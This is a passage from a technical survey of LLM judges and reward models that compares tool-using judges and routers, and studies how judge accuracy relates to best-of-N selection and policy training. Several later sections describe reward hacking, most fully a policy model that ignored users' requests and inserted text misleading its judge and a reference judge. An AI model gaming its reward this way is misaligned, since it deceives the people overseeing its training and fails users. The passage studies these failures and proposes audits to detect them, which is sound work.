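Dilution applies directly to judges, because a judge trained for a fixed number of updates gets fewer on open tasks when most of its data is checkable. If judges' accuracy also improves more slowly on open tasks, as chat quality did for Yin and colleagues' policy models, an even mixture would favour the checkable tasks.

Different reward scales matter less for judges, because J1 and similar judges get the same reward for a correct verdict on either kind of task. Under TIR-Judge's no-tool rule, however, the reward for a correct verdict reached with code does depend on the kind of task.

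Chat training changes the length and style of a policy model's answers, which may be one reason it interferes with mathematics. A judge ends with the same kind of verdict on checkable and open tasks, so its conflicts are more likely to come from the labels, when one source prefers the correct answer and another the clear one, and from the decision to run code. If the judge can't tell the two kinds of task apart, and one trains it to run code more often while the other trains it to do so less often, their gradients conflict directly.

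Some results weakly suggest that a judge's skills carry over from one kind of task to another. J1's largest version improved most on checkable answers despite training mostly on chat, and a HelpSteer3 reward model did better on coding benchmarks when trained on science and mathematics pairs than when trained on coding pairs. Neither result shows that training on checkable tasks improves verdicts on open ones, which is the benefit a developer would hope for when training a judge on program-checked answers.

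A direct test would train one judge on 5,000 open pairs, a second on 5,000 checkable pairs, and a third on all 10,000. The third would get twice as many updates, so that it gets as much practice on each kind as the judge trained only on that kind. None would have a no-tool rule, and all three would be tested on both kinds of task. TIR-Judge's single-domain versions can't replace this test because they may have had unequal amounts of training.

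Comparing the third judge with the first on open tasks would show whether the checkable pairs help or interfere. The second judge's results on open tasks would show whether checkable practice alone is useful. If the third judge does worse than the first, the call rates would help explain why. If it runs code on many more open prompts than the first and its extra mistakes are mostly on those prompts, needless tool calls are the likely cause. If its call rate on open prompts is as low as the first judge's, the cause is probably a conflict over what counts as a better answer.

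## Judges that use fixed rules, prompts or search to decide what to check

A developer can add a separate step that first picks the checks based on the request, or write a fixed prompt with instructions for each kind of task, instead of training the judge to decide when to call a tool. These designs need little or no training of the judge, and the developer can inspect the choice of check separately from the verdict. They work well only if someone has thought of the right checks in advance.

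### Tool use copied from examples

Li, Chai and colleagues (2023), in *Tool-Augmented Reward Modeling*, gave a reward model seven tools: a calculator, a code interpreter, a translator, a calendar, a weather service, Wikipedia and Google. Their model, Themis, scores one answer at a time. It writes down whether it needs a tool, calls one, reads the result, writes a rationale and then outputs a number.

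Themis learned by imitation when to call a tool. For its training data, GPT-4 wrote many of the wrong answers, chose the tool calls and wrote the rationales, while people ran the tools. Li and colleagues then trained Vicuna-7B, an open model, on 13,604 examples to reproduce the tool calls and rationales and to score the better answer higher. The table compares Themis with a reward model also trained from Vicuna-7B on the same questions, but without tools.

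| Tool the question calls for | Without tools | Themis |
|---|---|---|
| Translator | 33.7% | 90.9% |
| Calendar | 84.0% | 100% |
| Weather | 83.5% | 100% |
| Code | 88.4% | 99.5% |
| Calculator | 94.2% | 98.1% |
| Wikipedia | 92.6% | 93.3% |
| Google | 72.4% | 64.9% |
| Several tools | 81.3% | 99.3% |
| All questions | 75.6% | 93.3% |

The Google result is an early example of mixed training lowering a judge's score. Themis scored 76.1% on the Google questions when it trained only on them. Training on all the tools together lowered this by 11 points, to below the score of the model without tools. Li and colleagues attribute the drop to the questions' varied sources, including Reddit, which overlap with the domains of other tools.

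Li and colleagues also included examples without tools, to teach Themis when not to use them. But every category in the table involves a tool, so these results don't show whether Themis learned this. On 150 pairs from a collection of human preferences about chat, Themis scored 55.0% without further training, barely better than guessing.

Some later designs replaced imitation with reinforcement learning, as TIR-Judge does for code. In others, the model that gives the score no longer decides what to check.

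### A separate step that picks the checks

The group behind VerIF chose the second direction. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, built RewardAgent, which judges a pair of responses as follows:

1. A language model, the *router*, reads the instruction and picks a constraint check, a factuality check, both or neither. Its prompt describes when each one applies.
2. The constraint check lists the countable demands and writes a Python function for each. It repairs code that crashes. A response's score is the share of demands it meets.
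3. The factuality check looks for the main contradiction between the two responses, writes a query about it, gathers evidence and scores both responses. The evidence comes from a search engine or from the language model's own knowledge.
4. RewardAgent adds these scores to a preference score from a conventional reward model.

The total is

r = λ × p + Σ wᵢ × aᵢ,

where p is the preference score, aᵢ is the score from check i, and the sum covers only the checks that the router picked. Peng and colleagues set λ and all the weights w to 1.

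Adding two scores with equal weights doesn't give them equal influence if their scales differ. Suppose there are two birthday cards, A and B, and only A keeps to the word limit. The reward model gives A 0.55 and B 0.70, and the constraint check gives A 1 and B 0, so A wins by 1.55 to 0.70. If the reward model used a wider scale and gave A 3 and B 6, B would win by 6 to 4, even though the constraint check correctly favored A.

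Peng and colleagues compared the router with a version that always ran the right kind of check for each benchmark. That version checked factuality on the chat part of RM-Bench and the knowledge part of JudgeBench, and constraints on IFBench. In the "no checks" rows, the language model scores each response directly.

| Language model and method | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
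| GPT-4o mini, no checks | 55.4% | 58.8% | 58.8% |
| GPT-4o mini, router | 73.1% | 68.2% | 75.5% |
| GPT-4o mini, right check given | 76.7% | 70.1% | 77.5% |
| Llama3-8B, no checks | 44.8% | 55.5% | 57.2% |
| Llama3-8B, router | 66.4% | 52.9% | 66.9% |
| Llama3-8B, right check given | 79.5% | 73.1% | 68.5% |

The checks help a great deal, and with GPT-4o mini the router lowers scores by only two to four points. With the smaller Llama model, it lowers them by 13 points on RM-Bench and 20 on JudgeBench, where the routed system does worse than direct scoring. A small model may therefore choose checks poorly even when it can carry them out, with help from a separate coding model for the constraints.

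Findeis and colleagues' system chooses tools based on the responses instead of the request. A language model answers fixed questions about each response, such as whether the text might benefit from running code. If the model picks any tools, the system runs them and adds their results to a final prompt that asks for a verdict. If it picks none, an ordinary judge decides, which is meant to prevent worse performance on other kinds of task. When a tool seems useful for only one of the two responses, the system chooses between these two routes at random.

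To check code, OpenAI's interpreter can write extra unit tests and run them in several steps, but the judge receives only its final conclusion. Findeis and colleagues added a separate mathematics checker after the ordinary code tool did not transfer well to mathematics in preliminary tests.

This procedure can recognise code, but it does not measure whether the judge needs help with it. The gain of 34 points on competition programs and the loss of up to 9% on simple ones both involved responses full of code. A written rule can therefore use the same domain shortcut that a model learns in training, though a developer can at least read the rule.

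Results on the hard mathematics pairs may also overstate how much a typical user would gain from tools. Findeis and colleagues kept 116 school problems that GPT-4o had failed to solve and used its wrong answers as the losing responses. Without a tool, a judge built on GPT-4o would probably repeat those mistakes.

RM-R1, a text-only judge from 2025, uses a similar division to choose how to reason. It first classifies the prompt as chat or reasoning. For chat, it writes criteria and compares the responses against them. For reasoning, it solves the problem itself and compares the responses with its own solution, which suits a question such as the sum of the numbers from 1 to 100. A request for a birthday card of exactly 50 words fits neither class well. If RM-R1 treats it as chat, the word limit can become one of the criteria, but the judge still has to count the words by reading them. Neither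 method helps when the answer depends on a fact the model doesn't know.

### What search can check

Whether a task is checkable or open depends partly on the judge's tools. A judge with only a Python interpreter has to rely on its memory for the date a hospital opened, because no short program can compute it, but a judge with a search engine can look it up. Search gives a weaker check than a unit test, because the judge has to interpret the results, which may be wrong, out of date or about something else.

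Search also takes more work for long answers. The tool that Findeis and colleagues use splits each response into single claims, rewrites each one so that it makes sense alone, and searches the web for support. To test it, they took pairs of long answers and inserted errors into one answer in each pair. When they did not declare a tie, non-expert human annotators agreed with the correct label 76.8% of the time. The best judges with search reached about 80%.

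To limit searches, RewardAgent looks up only the main point on which two responses differ. Replacing the model's own knowledge with Google results lowered its overall score from 72.5% to 70.3%. Its score fell by 7.5 points on JudgeBench but rose slightly on IFBench. Peng and colleagues suggest that the search results contained noise or irrelevant material.

In *OPENREWARD*, Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained a judge to search. OpenReward compares two long answers and can query Wikipedia, scientific papers on arXiv, or medical papers on PubMed. Its prompt encourages it to search and tells it to stop after two failed attempts.

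The researchers made more than 27,000 training pairs without human labels. They asked a language model to write a question that a given document could answer. A model then answered the question twice, once with the document and once without it, and they labelled the answer written with the document as better.

For training they used GRPO with the reward

R = R_v + 0.5 × R_v × R_t,

where R_v is 1 for a correct verdict and R_t is 1 for choosing the right search tool; both are otherwise 0. A correct verdict earns 1.5 with the right search and 1 without it. The bonus works in the opposite direction from TIR-Judge's no-tool rule. It makes searching worthwhile even if accuracy falls from 90% to 61%, because 1.5 × 0.61 is 0.915. This does little harm when almost every training question needs outside evidence. On a mixture with condolence notes, it would teach the judge to search for no reason,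 if any search counted as right there.

Hu and colleagues varied the reward to test the effect of the bonus. When they rewarded only the verdict, the judge stopped searching, wrote less and became less accurate. When they gave the bonus even for wrong verdicts, the judge searched too much. Doubling the bonus did not significantly change accuracy.

The first result is surprising if search makes verdicts more accurate, because the verdict reward should then favour searching. The untrained model may have searched too badly at first to benefit. The pairs may also contain clues that make searching unnecessary. In one pair that Hu and colleagues print, one answer begins with the statement that "the provided information" does not discuss the method in question, while the other names the competition where researchers used it. A judge could guess from this which answer came from a model with the document.

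The table gives accuracy on new pairs made in the same way. All three trained judges have 7 billion parameters and started from the same model.

| Judge | Wikipedia | Science | Medicine | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70.0% | 48.2% | 44.0% | 54.1% |
| GPT-4o with search | 76.4% | 58.6% | 53.4% | 62.8% |
| RM-R1 | 55.4% | 54.8% | 52.3% | 54.2% |
| RM-R1, trained further on these pairs | 66.0% | 73.0% | 65.0% | 68.0% |
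| OpenReward | 93.0% | 90.0% | 91.0% | 91.3% |

The last two rows are the fairest comparison because both judges trained on the same 27,000 pairs. Their 23-point difference suggests that search matters a great deal, although the training methods also differed. RM-R1's 14-point improvement shows that a judge can learn part of the labelling pattern without looking anything up.

The high scores make the labels look more certain than they are. DeepSeek-V3.1 agreed with only 33% of the medical labels, and 34% when it could search. Either the model favors fluent answers written from memory, or some of the answers written without the document are better. Hu and colleagues asked three volunteers to rate the judges' explanations, but those ratings do not show which answer should have won.

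OpenReward also did fairly well on two older benchmarks that differ from its training data, averaging 78.5%, compared with 78.1% for RRM-7B, a text-only judge trained on 420,000 examples. An example from chat data suggests that search may contribute little there. When comparing answers to a question about foreign influences on Romanian culture, OpenReward searches Wikipedia and finds a passage consistent with answer A. It then chooses A mainly because A is more detailed, which it had already noted before the search.

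### Finding or writing a reward function

A router needs a list of checks to choose from. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RLAR*, let a language model extend the list. RLAR supplies rewards for training policy models, and its functions can use a reference answer, which a judge normally lacks. For each prompt it works as follows:

1. GPT-5 looks at the prompt, the response, the reference and the available reward functions.
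2. If one of the functions suits the task, GPT-5 selects it.
3. Otherwise it writes a scoring program, or searches the model-sharing site Hugging Face for a small reward model and writes the code to run it.
4. The new function has to pass a check before it joins the list.

Training with RLAR raised the average score across mathematics, code, translation and chat from 37.8 to 41.7 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 29.1 to 47.2 for Qwen3-8B. The published gains of 10.4% and 61.9% are relative to those starting scores. When Feng and colleagues picked functions at random from the finished list, results fell on almost every benchmark, so performance depends on which function is chosen as well as on which functions are available.

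They also tested the choice separately, on about 400 prompts from RewardBench 2 with records from 50 existing reward models. The best single reward model passed 87.2% of the prompts. Choosing a model for each prompt raised this to 88.2% with GPT-4o as the chooser and 90.4% with GPT-5.1. A perfect chooser would have reached 93.5%. GPT-5.1 therefore achieved about half of the possible improvement, a gain of only 13 prompts.

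RLAR's weakness is that a suitable function may not exist. It found no specialised reward model for 44% of essay-writing prompts and 47% of prompts to supply missing passages, and used a general one instead. It also relies on the descriptions that developers publish with their models, which Feng and colleagues warn may be outdated or deliberately misleading.

Of the 118 scoring programs it wrote, 112 ran without errors. To pass that test, a program only has to accept a small example and return a number. A program that miscounts list items would pass, just as the faulty count in TIR-Judge's judgment earned full marks for clean code.

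RLAR sent 96.4% of its calls to learned reward models and very few to programs. That split is hard to explain, because about half of the training set was mathematics and code. The appendix that reports the figure also describes a different set of tasks, including summaries and essays, so the figure may come from those tasks.

### One birthday card, several designs

The table shows how each design would probably handle the request for the funny birthday card of exactly 50 words, where only the duller reply is the right length. These predictions are based on each design's instructions and tools.

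| Design | Probable handling of the card | Error that a log would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| RewardAgent | Counts the words and adds a preference score | The router skipped the count, or the sum outweighed it |
| Findeis and colleagues | Sees no code or mathematics in the replies, uses the ordinary judge | The system picked no tool |
| RM-R1 | Classes it as chat, counts by reading | Wrong class, missing criterion or wrong count |
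| OpenReward | Has no tool that counts | A search that cannot help |
| RLAR | Uses a general or creative-writing reward model, or writes a length check | The chosen function ignores length |
| TIR-Judge | May count with code or only read | A faulty program, but no separate record of why it ran none |

RLAR could lose a creative writing task's word limit. Before RLAR looks for a new function, one of its prompts reduces the task to a label of at most three words, such as "creative writing", which would omit the limit.

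A separate router makes missed checks easy to measure. A developer can mark by hand which of 200 requests contain a requirement that can be checked by counting, compare those marks with the router's choices, and then edit one sentence of the router's prompt to correct its mistakes. If the judge instead learned when to run code through training, the developer can see that it made no call, but needs paired prompts to find out what influenced that choice and more training to change the behavior.

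The learned design also has advantages. It can write a check that nobody listed, such as whether every line of the card starts with a letter of the grandmother's name. It can also learn from its mistakes which counts it gets wrong when it relies on reading alone, information that a router doesn't have if it sees only the request.

Skipping a useful check usually loses more points than running a needless one. In the earlier made-up example, running code gains 20 points on checkable tasks and loses 5 on open ones, and half the tasks are of each kind. Running code on everything therefore gains 7.5 points on average. A router that runs code on 70% of the checkable tasks and none of the open ones gains 7.0. A router that runs code on all the checkable tasks and 30% of the open ones gains 9.25. With gains like these, a developer should write the router's prompt so that it chooses code in unclear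 cases.

None of these papers compares learned and fixed decisions about when to use tools on the same judge, tools and data. The closest evidence is that TIR-Judge outperforms untrained Qwen3-8B with the same tool, which favours training for small models. But that training also taught the judge to write better programs and to match the labels. A fairer test would keep the trained judge and use a router to control when it may run code.

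## How judges perform when they select or train other models

A judge's accuracy on a fixed set of response pairs may not show how useful the judge is for selecting answers or training a policy model. Selecting the answer that the judge rates highest favors answers that it overrates, and training then makes such answers more common.

Suppose 2% of a policy model's answers contain an impressive list of invented references, and the judge's only mistake is to rate these bad answers above all others. The judge is about 96% accurate on random pairs, because only 3.9% of them contain exactly one such answer. When it chooses from 16 answers, it picks a bad one 28% of the time, because that is how often at least one of the 16 has invented references. With 64 answers, it picks a bad one 73% of the time.

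In training with groups of eight, about 15% of groups contain such an answer at first. It earns the highest reward in its group, so the policy model writes more answers like it, until they fill nearly every group. This is *reward hacking*, in which a model earns high rewards by exploiting errors in the reward. A judge that is wrong on a random 20% of pairs is less accurate but might train a better model, because random errors mostly slow learning and don't consistently favour one kind of bad answer.

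### TIR-Judge's best-of-16 test

Xu and colleagues tested how well TIR-Judge selects answers on two years of the AIME, on BigCodeBench (programming tasks) and on IFEval (instructions that can be checked by counting). For each AIME problem, a policy model wrote 16 answers and the judge chose one. For the other two tests, they reused answers from an existing collection. The table shows how many tasks the chosen answers solved when the 8-billion-parameter Zero model was the judge. A majority vote picks the most common answer without a judge.

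| Test and policy model | One answer | Majority vote | RRM-7B, pairwise | TIR-Judge, pointwise | TIR-Judge, pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (30 problems), Qwen-2.5-32B | 3 | 4 | 8 | 3 | 13 |
| AIME 2024, Gemma-3-27B | 5 | 9 | 11 | 11 | 14 |
| AIME 2024, R1-Distill-8B | 23 | 24 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| AIME 2024, Qwen-3-32B-Think | 24 | 26 | 25 | 26 | 25 |
| BigCodeBench (1,139 tasks), DeepSeek-Coder | 285 | 328 | 379 | 371 | 448 |
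| BigCodeBench, Qwen-2.5-7B-Coder | 358 | 401 | 434 | 472 | 473 |
| IFEval (541 prompts), Qwen-2.5-32B | 425 | 436 | 436 | 438 | 465 |
| IFEval, Qwen-2.5-72B | 446 | 457 | 454 | 459 | 476 |

On the AIME, the pairwise judge helps only the two weaker policy models. With Qwen-2.5-32B, it selects 13 correct answers and a majority vote selects four, presumably because the correct answer is often in the minority. With Qwen-3-32B-Think, the judge selects 25 and the vote selects 26, a difference too small to matter. Results on the 2025 problems are similar, with 14 against four for Qwen-2.5-32B and 24 each for Qwen-3-32B-Think.

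Some of the gain may come from the judge solving the problem with the help of code, then choosing the answer that matches its own. In that case, a user could get the same benefit by asking the judge directly. Xu and colleagues do not report how many of the problems the judge can solve alone.

On IFEval, the text-only RRM-7B does no better than a majority vote, while TIR-Judge adds 19 to 29 correct responses. This fits TIR-Judge's large gain on countable instructions in the pairwise benchmarks.

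A knockout tournament among 16 answers has four rounds, so a judge needs to be very accurate to find a rare correct answer. If only one answer is correct and errors are independent, a judge with 94% accuracy on pairs selects that answer 78% of the time, while a judge with 76% accuracy selects it 33% of the time.

All four test sets consist of checkable tasks, so the results don't show whether TIR-Judge can pick the best of 16 responses to an open task, such as writing a condolence note. Xu and colleagues did not use TIR-Judge to train policy models, which they leave to future work.

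### Ties and easy pairs

The pointwise version of TIR-Judge does much worse than the pairwise version with Qwen-2.5-32B, and on most AIME rows it nearly matches the majority vote. Ties could explain this, because Xu and colleagues take a majority vote among the answers that share the highest score. A judge that gives most answers the same high score therefore adds little to the vote.

*Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) reports such bunching in two larger Qwen3 models. When judging solutions to research-level mathematics problems, they mostly gave scores near 10 out of 10, while two gpt-oss models used much more of the scale. TIR-Judge also starts from Qwen3 models, but its training may have changed how it uses the scale.

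Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured how much tied scores hurt selection on 5,000 chatbot prompts with four answers each. GPT-5 scored every answer from 0 to 100. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, but choosing the top-scored answer gave only 21% of the improvement over random choice that always choosing the best answer would give.

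One reason is that some prompts get poor answers from every model. Giving those answers low scores raises the judge's overall correlation but doesn't help it choose among the four answers to a prompt. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation was only 0.27. The judge also used only about 20 different scores, so 67% of pairs tied.

On 7,000 pairs, asking the same model to compare the two answers directly, instead of scoring them separately, reduced ties from 60% to 4% and raised the share of the possible improvement achieved from 21% to 61%. However, comparing all the pairs among four answers did worse than separate scoring in a stricter test that accounted for the computation used. A developer therefore has to test the selection procedure the judge will use.

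Easy comparisons can make a judge look better than it is. When Landesberg added deliberately unhelpful answers to the data, the correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82, although the judge was no better at telling the good answers apart. Pooling mathematics and chat could inflate a mixed judge's correlation in the same way if answers in one domain tend to score higher than those in the other.

### Equal accuracy, different results in training

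A judge's benchmark accuracy predicts how well it selects responses better than it predicts how well it trains other models. *RewardBench 2* (2025) concludes that a high score on its benchmark is a useful guide for best-of-N selection but is necessary, not sufficient, for reinforcement learning. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) also finds that a reward model with a higher benchmark score does not always train a better policy model. Its 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to reward longer answers, while the policy trained with a 72-billion-parameter one gave answers of much more stable length. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) calls the difference between a judge's accuracy and the quality of the resulting policy the "proxy gap".

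In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared two judges that reason in text, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, which scored within 0.6 points of each other on each of three benchmarks. They used each judge to train a copy of Qwen3-8B. Both copies earned steadily higher rewards. The copy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on tests of chat, science, coding and instruction following, but the average score of the copy trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

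They suggest that RRM-32B was more often right for the wrong reason. In one of their examples, a user has frozen during a presentation. The judge correctly prefers the kinder of two replies, but only because that reply has bullet points. A policy model trained with that judge could learn to add bullet points without becoming kinder.

To measure how often judges reach correct verdicts for unsound reasons, Lai and colleagues had Gemini-3-Pro compare each judge's reasons with reference reasons. On HelpSteer3 pairs, 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts had unsound reasons, compared with 40% of Qwen3-14B's. Across the judges they used for training, the correlation between a judge's benchmark accuracy and the performance of the policy trained with it was 0.22 to 0.38, depending on the benchmark. When they counted a verdict as correct only if its reasons were also sound, the correlation rose to between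 0.92 and 0.96.

That measure may be worse than it looks. The comparison covers only a handful of judges, so the one whose policy collapsed could account for much of the correlation. Gemini-3-Pro also wrote the reference reasons and then checked judges against them, so a judge may score well partly by reasoning like Gemini.

Rewarding a judge only for its verdict can make its reasons worse. Training Qwen3-14B this way raised its accuracy on HelpSteer3 from 74.1% to 75.5%, but the share of correct verdicts with unsound reasons rose from 40% to 47%. Requiring sound reasons as well reduced that share to 29%. A policy model trained with this second judge averaged 61.7% over eight tests, compared with 59.4% for one trained with the verdict-only judge.

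This is a concern for J1 and TIR-Judge, whose rewards also ignore the quality of the reasoning. A word count gives TIR-Judge a sound reason to reject a birthday card that is too long, but its reward does not depend on whether the verdict follows from the count.

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) points out that ordinary accuracy treats all wrong rankings as equally harmful, although some do no damage in training or even help. It proposes versions of accuracy that weight errors by their harm. These measures usually predict the trained model's performance better, but the correlation can still be weak.

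### Training policy models against a reference judge

Liu and colleagues studied training on open tasks, with gpt-oss-120b as a reference judge in place of people. They used its scores, from 0 to 9, to train smaller judges, which were Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. None of the judges had tools.

Some of the small judges output only a score. Others reasoned first, and most of these began by imitating the reference judge's written reasoning. They then trained with GRPO, where a judge that predicts the score ŝ when the label is s earns

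1 − (ŝ − s)² / 81.

Predicting 7 when the label is 9 therefore earns 0.95, and predicting 0 earns nothing.

Next, Liu and colleagues used rewards from the small judges to train policy models with 4 to 8 billion parameters for up to 1,200 steps. The reference judge scored the policy models' answers to 1,000 new prompts, so they could compare its scores during training with those from the judge that supplied the rewards.

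The policies eventually earned close to the maximum reward from most of the small judges. Their scores from the reference judge differed much more. In the table, agreement is measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to kappa, multiplied by 100.

| Judge that supplied the rewards | Agreement with the reference judge | Policy's final score from the reference judge |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, score only | 87.8 | Low |
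| 14B, score only, with rubrics | 89.7 | Low |
| 8B, reasons, no imitation | 86.0 | Low |
| 4B, reasons, imitated the reference | 85.9 | High |
| 8B, reasons, imitated the reference | 89.3 | High |

Agreement on fixed answers did not predict which judges would succeed by this standard. Policies trained with the highest-agreement judge ended with low scores, while those trained with the lowest-agreement judge ended with high scores. A larger score-only judge delayed the reward hacking but did not prevent it. A penalty for moving too far from the starting model did not prevent it either.

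The 8-billion-parameter judge in the last row wrote about 980 tokens (words or parts of words) of reasoning before each score. Versions that imitated shorter reasoning, averaging about 200 or 40 tokens, trained policies with lower average scores.

### How the high scores came about

Liu and colleagues read 100 outputs from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge. Despite its high scores, the model consistently failed to do what users asked and added text that misled the judge about the quality of its answers. Its scores from the reference judge rose slowly for most of the training and then jumped, probably when the model learned this strategy. Liu and colleagues rewrote the reference judge's instructions several times to include warnings about the pattern, but it still gave these answers high scores.

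The strategy also worked on Arena-Hard, where GPT-4.1 compares each answer with one from another model. The Llama model scored 89.6% on creative writing, above Gemini 2.5's 85.2%, but only 39.1% on a harder set of technical questions. Another Llama model, trained with a pairwise judge, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the technical questions, both close to OpenAI's o3. That judge agreed with the reference judge on 94.8% of fixed pairs. With the 4-billion-parameter judge, policies that started from Qwen models did worse, so the result depends partly on the starting model.

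Models trained with the score-only judges produced answers that fooled those judges but not the reference judge. When trained with the reasoning judges, the Llama model produced answers that fooled both them and the reference judge. The reasoning judges may have picked up the reference judge's weaknesses as well as its skill by imitating its reasoning.

A code tool might not have prevented this. One of the printed requests is for at least 350 words on habits that lead to success. A program can count the words in an answer but cannot check whether they discuss habits.

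### What a reference model can establish

A reference model is cheap and consistent, and it can judge far more answers than people can. The same model labels the training data and evaluates the policies, so the experiment has a single standard. If the training judge's rewards rise while the reference model's scores fall, the policy has learned something that the training judge rewards but the reference model does not. This is good evidence of reward hacking even if the reference model's judgments differ from human preference.

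When both scores rise, the experiment shows only that the answers score well with the reference judge, not that people prefer them. Here, a few minutes of reading showed that the answers were useless. A second model provides a real check only if it makes different mistakes from the first. GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b both come from OpenAI, which may be one reason the same strategy worked on both.

### What an average can hide

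On checkable tasks, a developer can audit a judge with a program that compares stored solutions with the answers the judge selects, or with those the policy model writes during training. If the judge's rewards rise but the share of correct answers does not, the developer can stop the run. The audit can miss errors when the program is faulty, but it takes little enough compute to repeat at every stage.

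People, or another model with weaknesses of its own, must do most of the auditing on open tasks. A judge trained on both checkable and open tasks can therefore pass a thorough audit on the checkable ones while its errors on the open ones go unnoticed.

Averaging makes this worse when most of the test tasks are checkable. The made-up results below are for a judge that decides whether to run code based on how the prompt looks.

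| Kind of request | Pairs in the test | Accuracy | Call rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition problem | 700 | 92% | 95% |
| Friendly birthday card, exactly 50 words | 100 | 58% | 10% |
| Condolence note, no limits | 100 | 66% | 5% |
| Two correct explanations of a sum | 100 | 60% | 90% |

The judge is right on 828 of the 1,000 pairs, or about 83%. This figure and the average call rate of 77% are both uninformative because they combine very different results. The judge's accuracy averages 61% on the other three kinds of request, and its call rates range from 5% to 95%.

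### A test for judges that cover both kinds of task

A fuller test would use two judges trained on the same mixture and labels, one with a code tool and one without. It would follow them from fixed pairs to selection and then to training:

1. **Fixed pairs.** Report accuracy and call rate separately for the four kinds of request in the table. The birthday cards and the explanations matter most, because their style and their need for checking disagree. The two responses in each pair should be close in quality, so that easy pairs don't raise the score.
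2. **Selection.** Have one policy model write 16 answers to each prompt, and let each judge choose one. Report the share of the possible improvement for each kind of request, along with the rate of ties for pointwise judges. A program can identify the correct answers to the competition problems. People have to compare the condolence notes, without knowing which one the judge chose.
3. **Training.** Use each judge to train a copy of the same policy model, and save the copy at regular intervals. On checkable prompts, plot the judge's reward beside the program's score. On open prompts, ask people to compare the saved copies' answers with those of the starting model, without telling them which is which.
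4. **Repeat the first step on the new answers.** Training changes what the policy model writes, so a judge that was accurate on the original pairs may no longer be. Its call rate may change too, for example if the new answers look more like mathematics.

If the judge with the tool does better than the one without it on the birthday cards and equally well on the condolence notes, the tool is helping without harming performance on open tasks. If the judge with the tool does worse on the notes, the developer can have it judge them again with the tool switched off to see whether the tool calls were the cause.

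A small human review can catch a failure as severe as the one Liu and colleagues found. With 100 comparisons, a 60% preference for one model's answers is two standard errors from an even split. Detecting a 55% preference takes about 400 comparisons. Reviewers should also answer a separate question, whether each response does what the user asked, because people can favour length and formatting too. They should read a random sample of answers and some of those with the highest rewards, where reward hacking is likely to appear first.

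If the judge's reward keeps rising after reviewers stop preferring the newer answers, the developer should go back to the last saved copy of the model whose answers they preferred.
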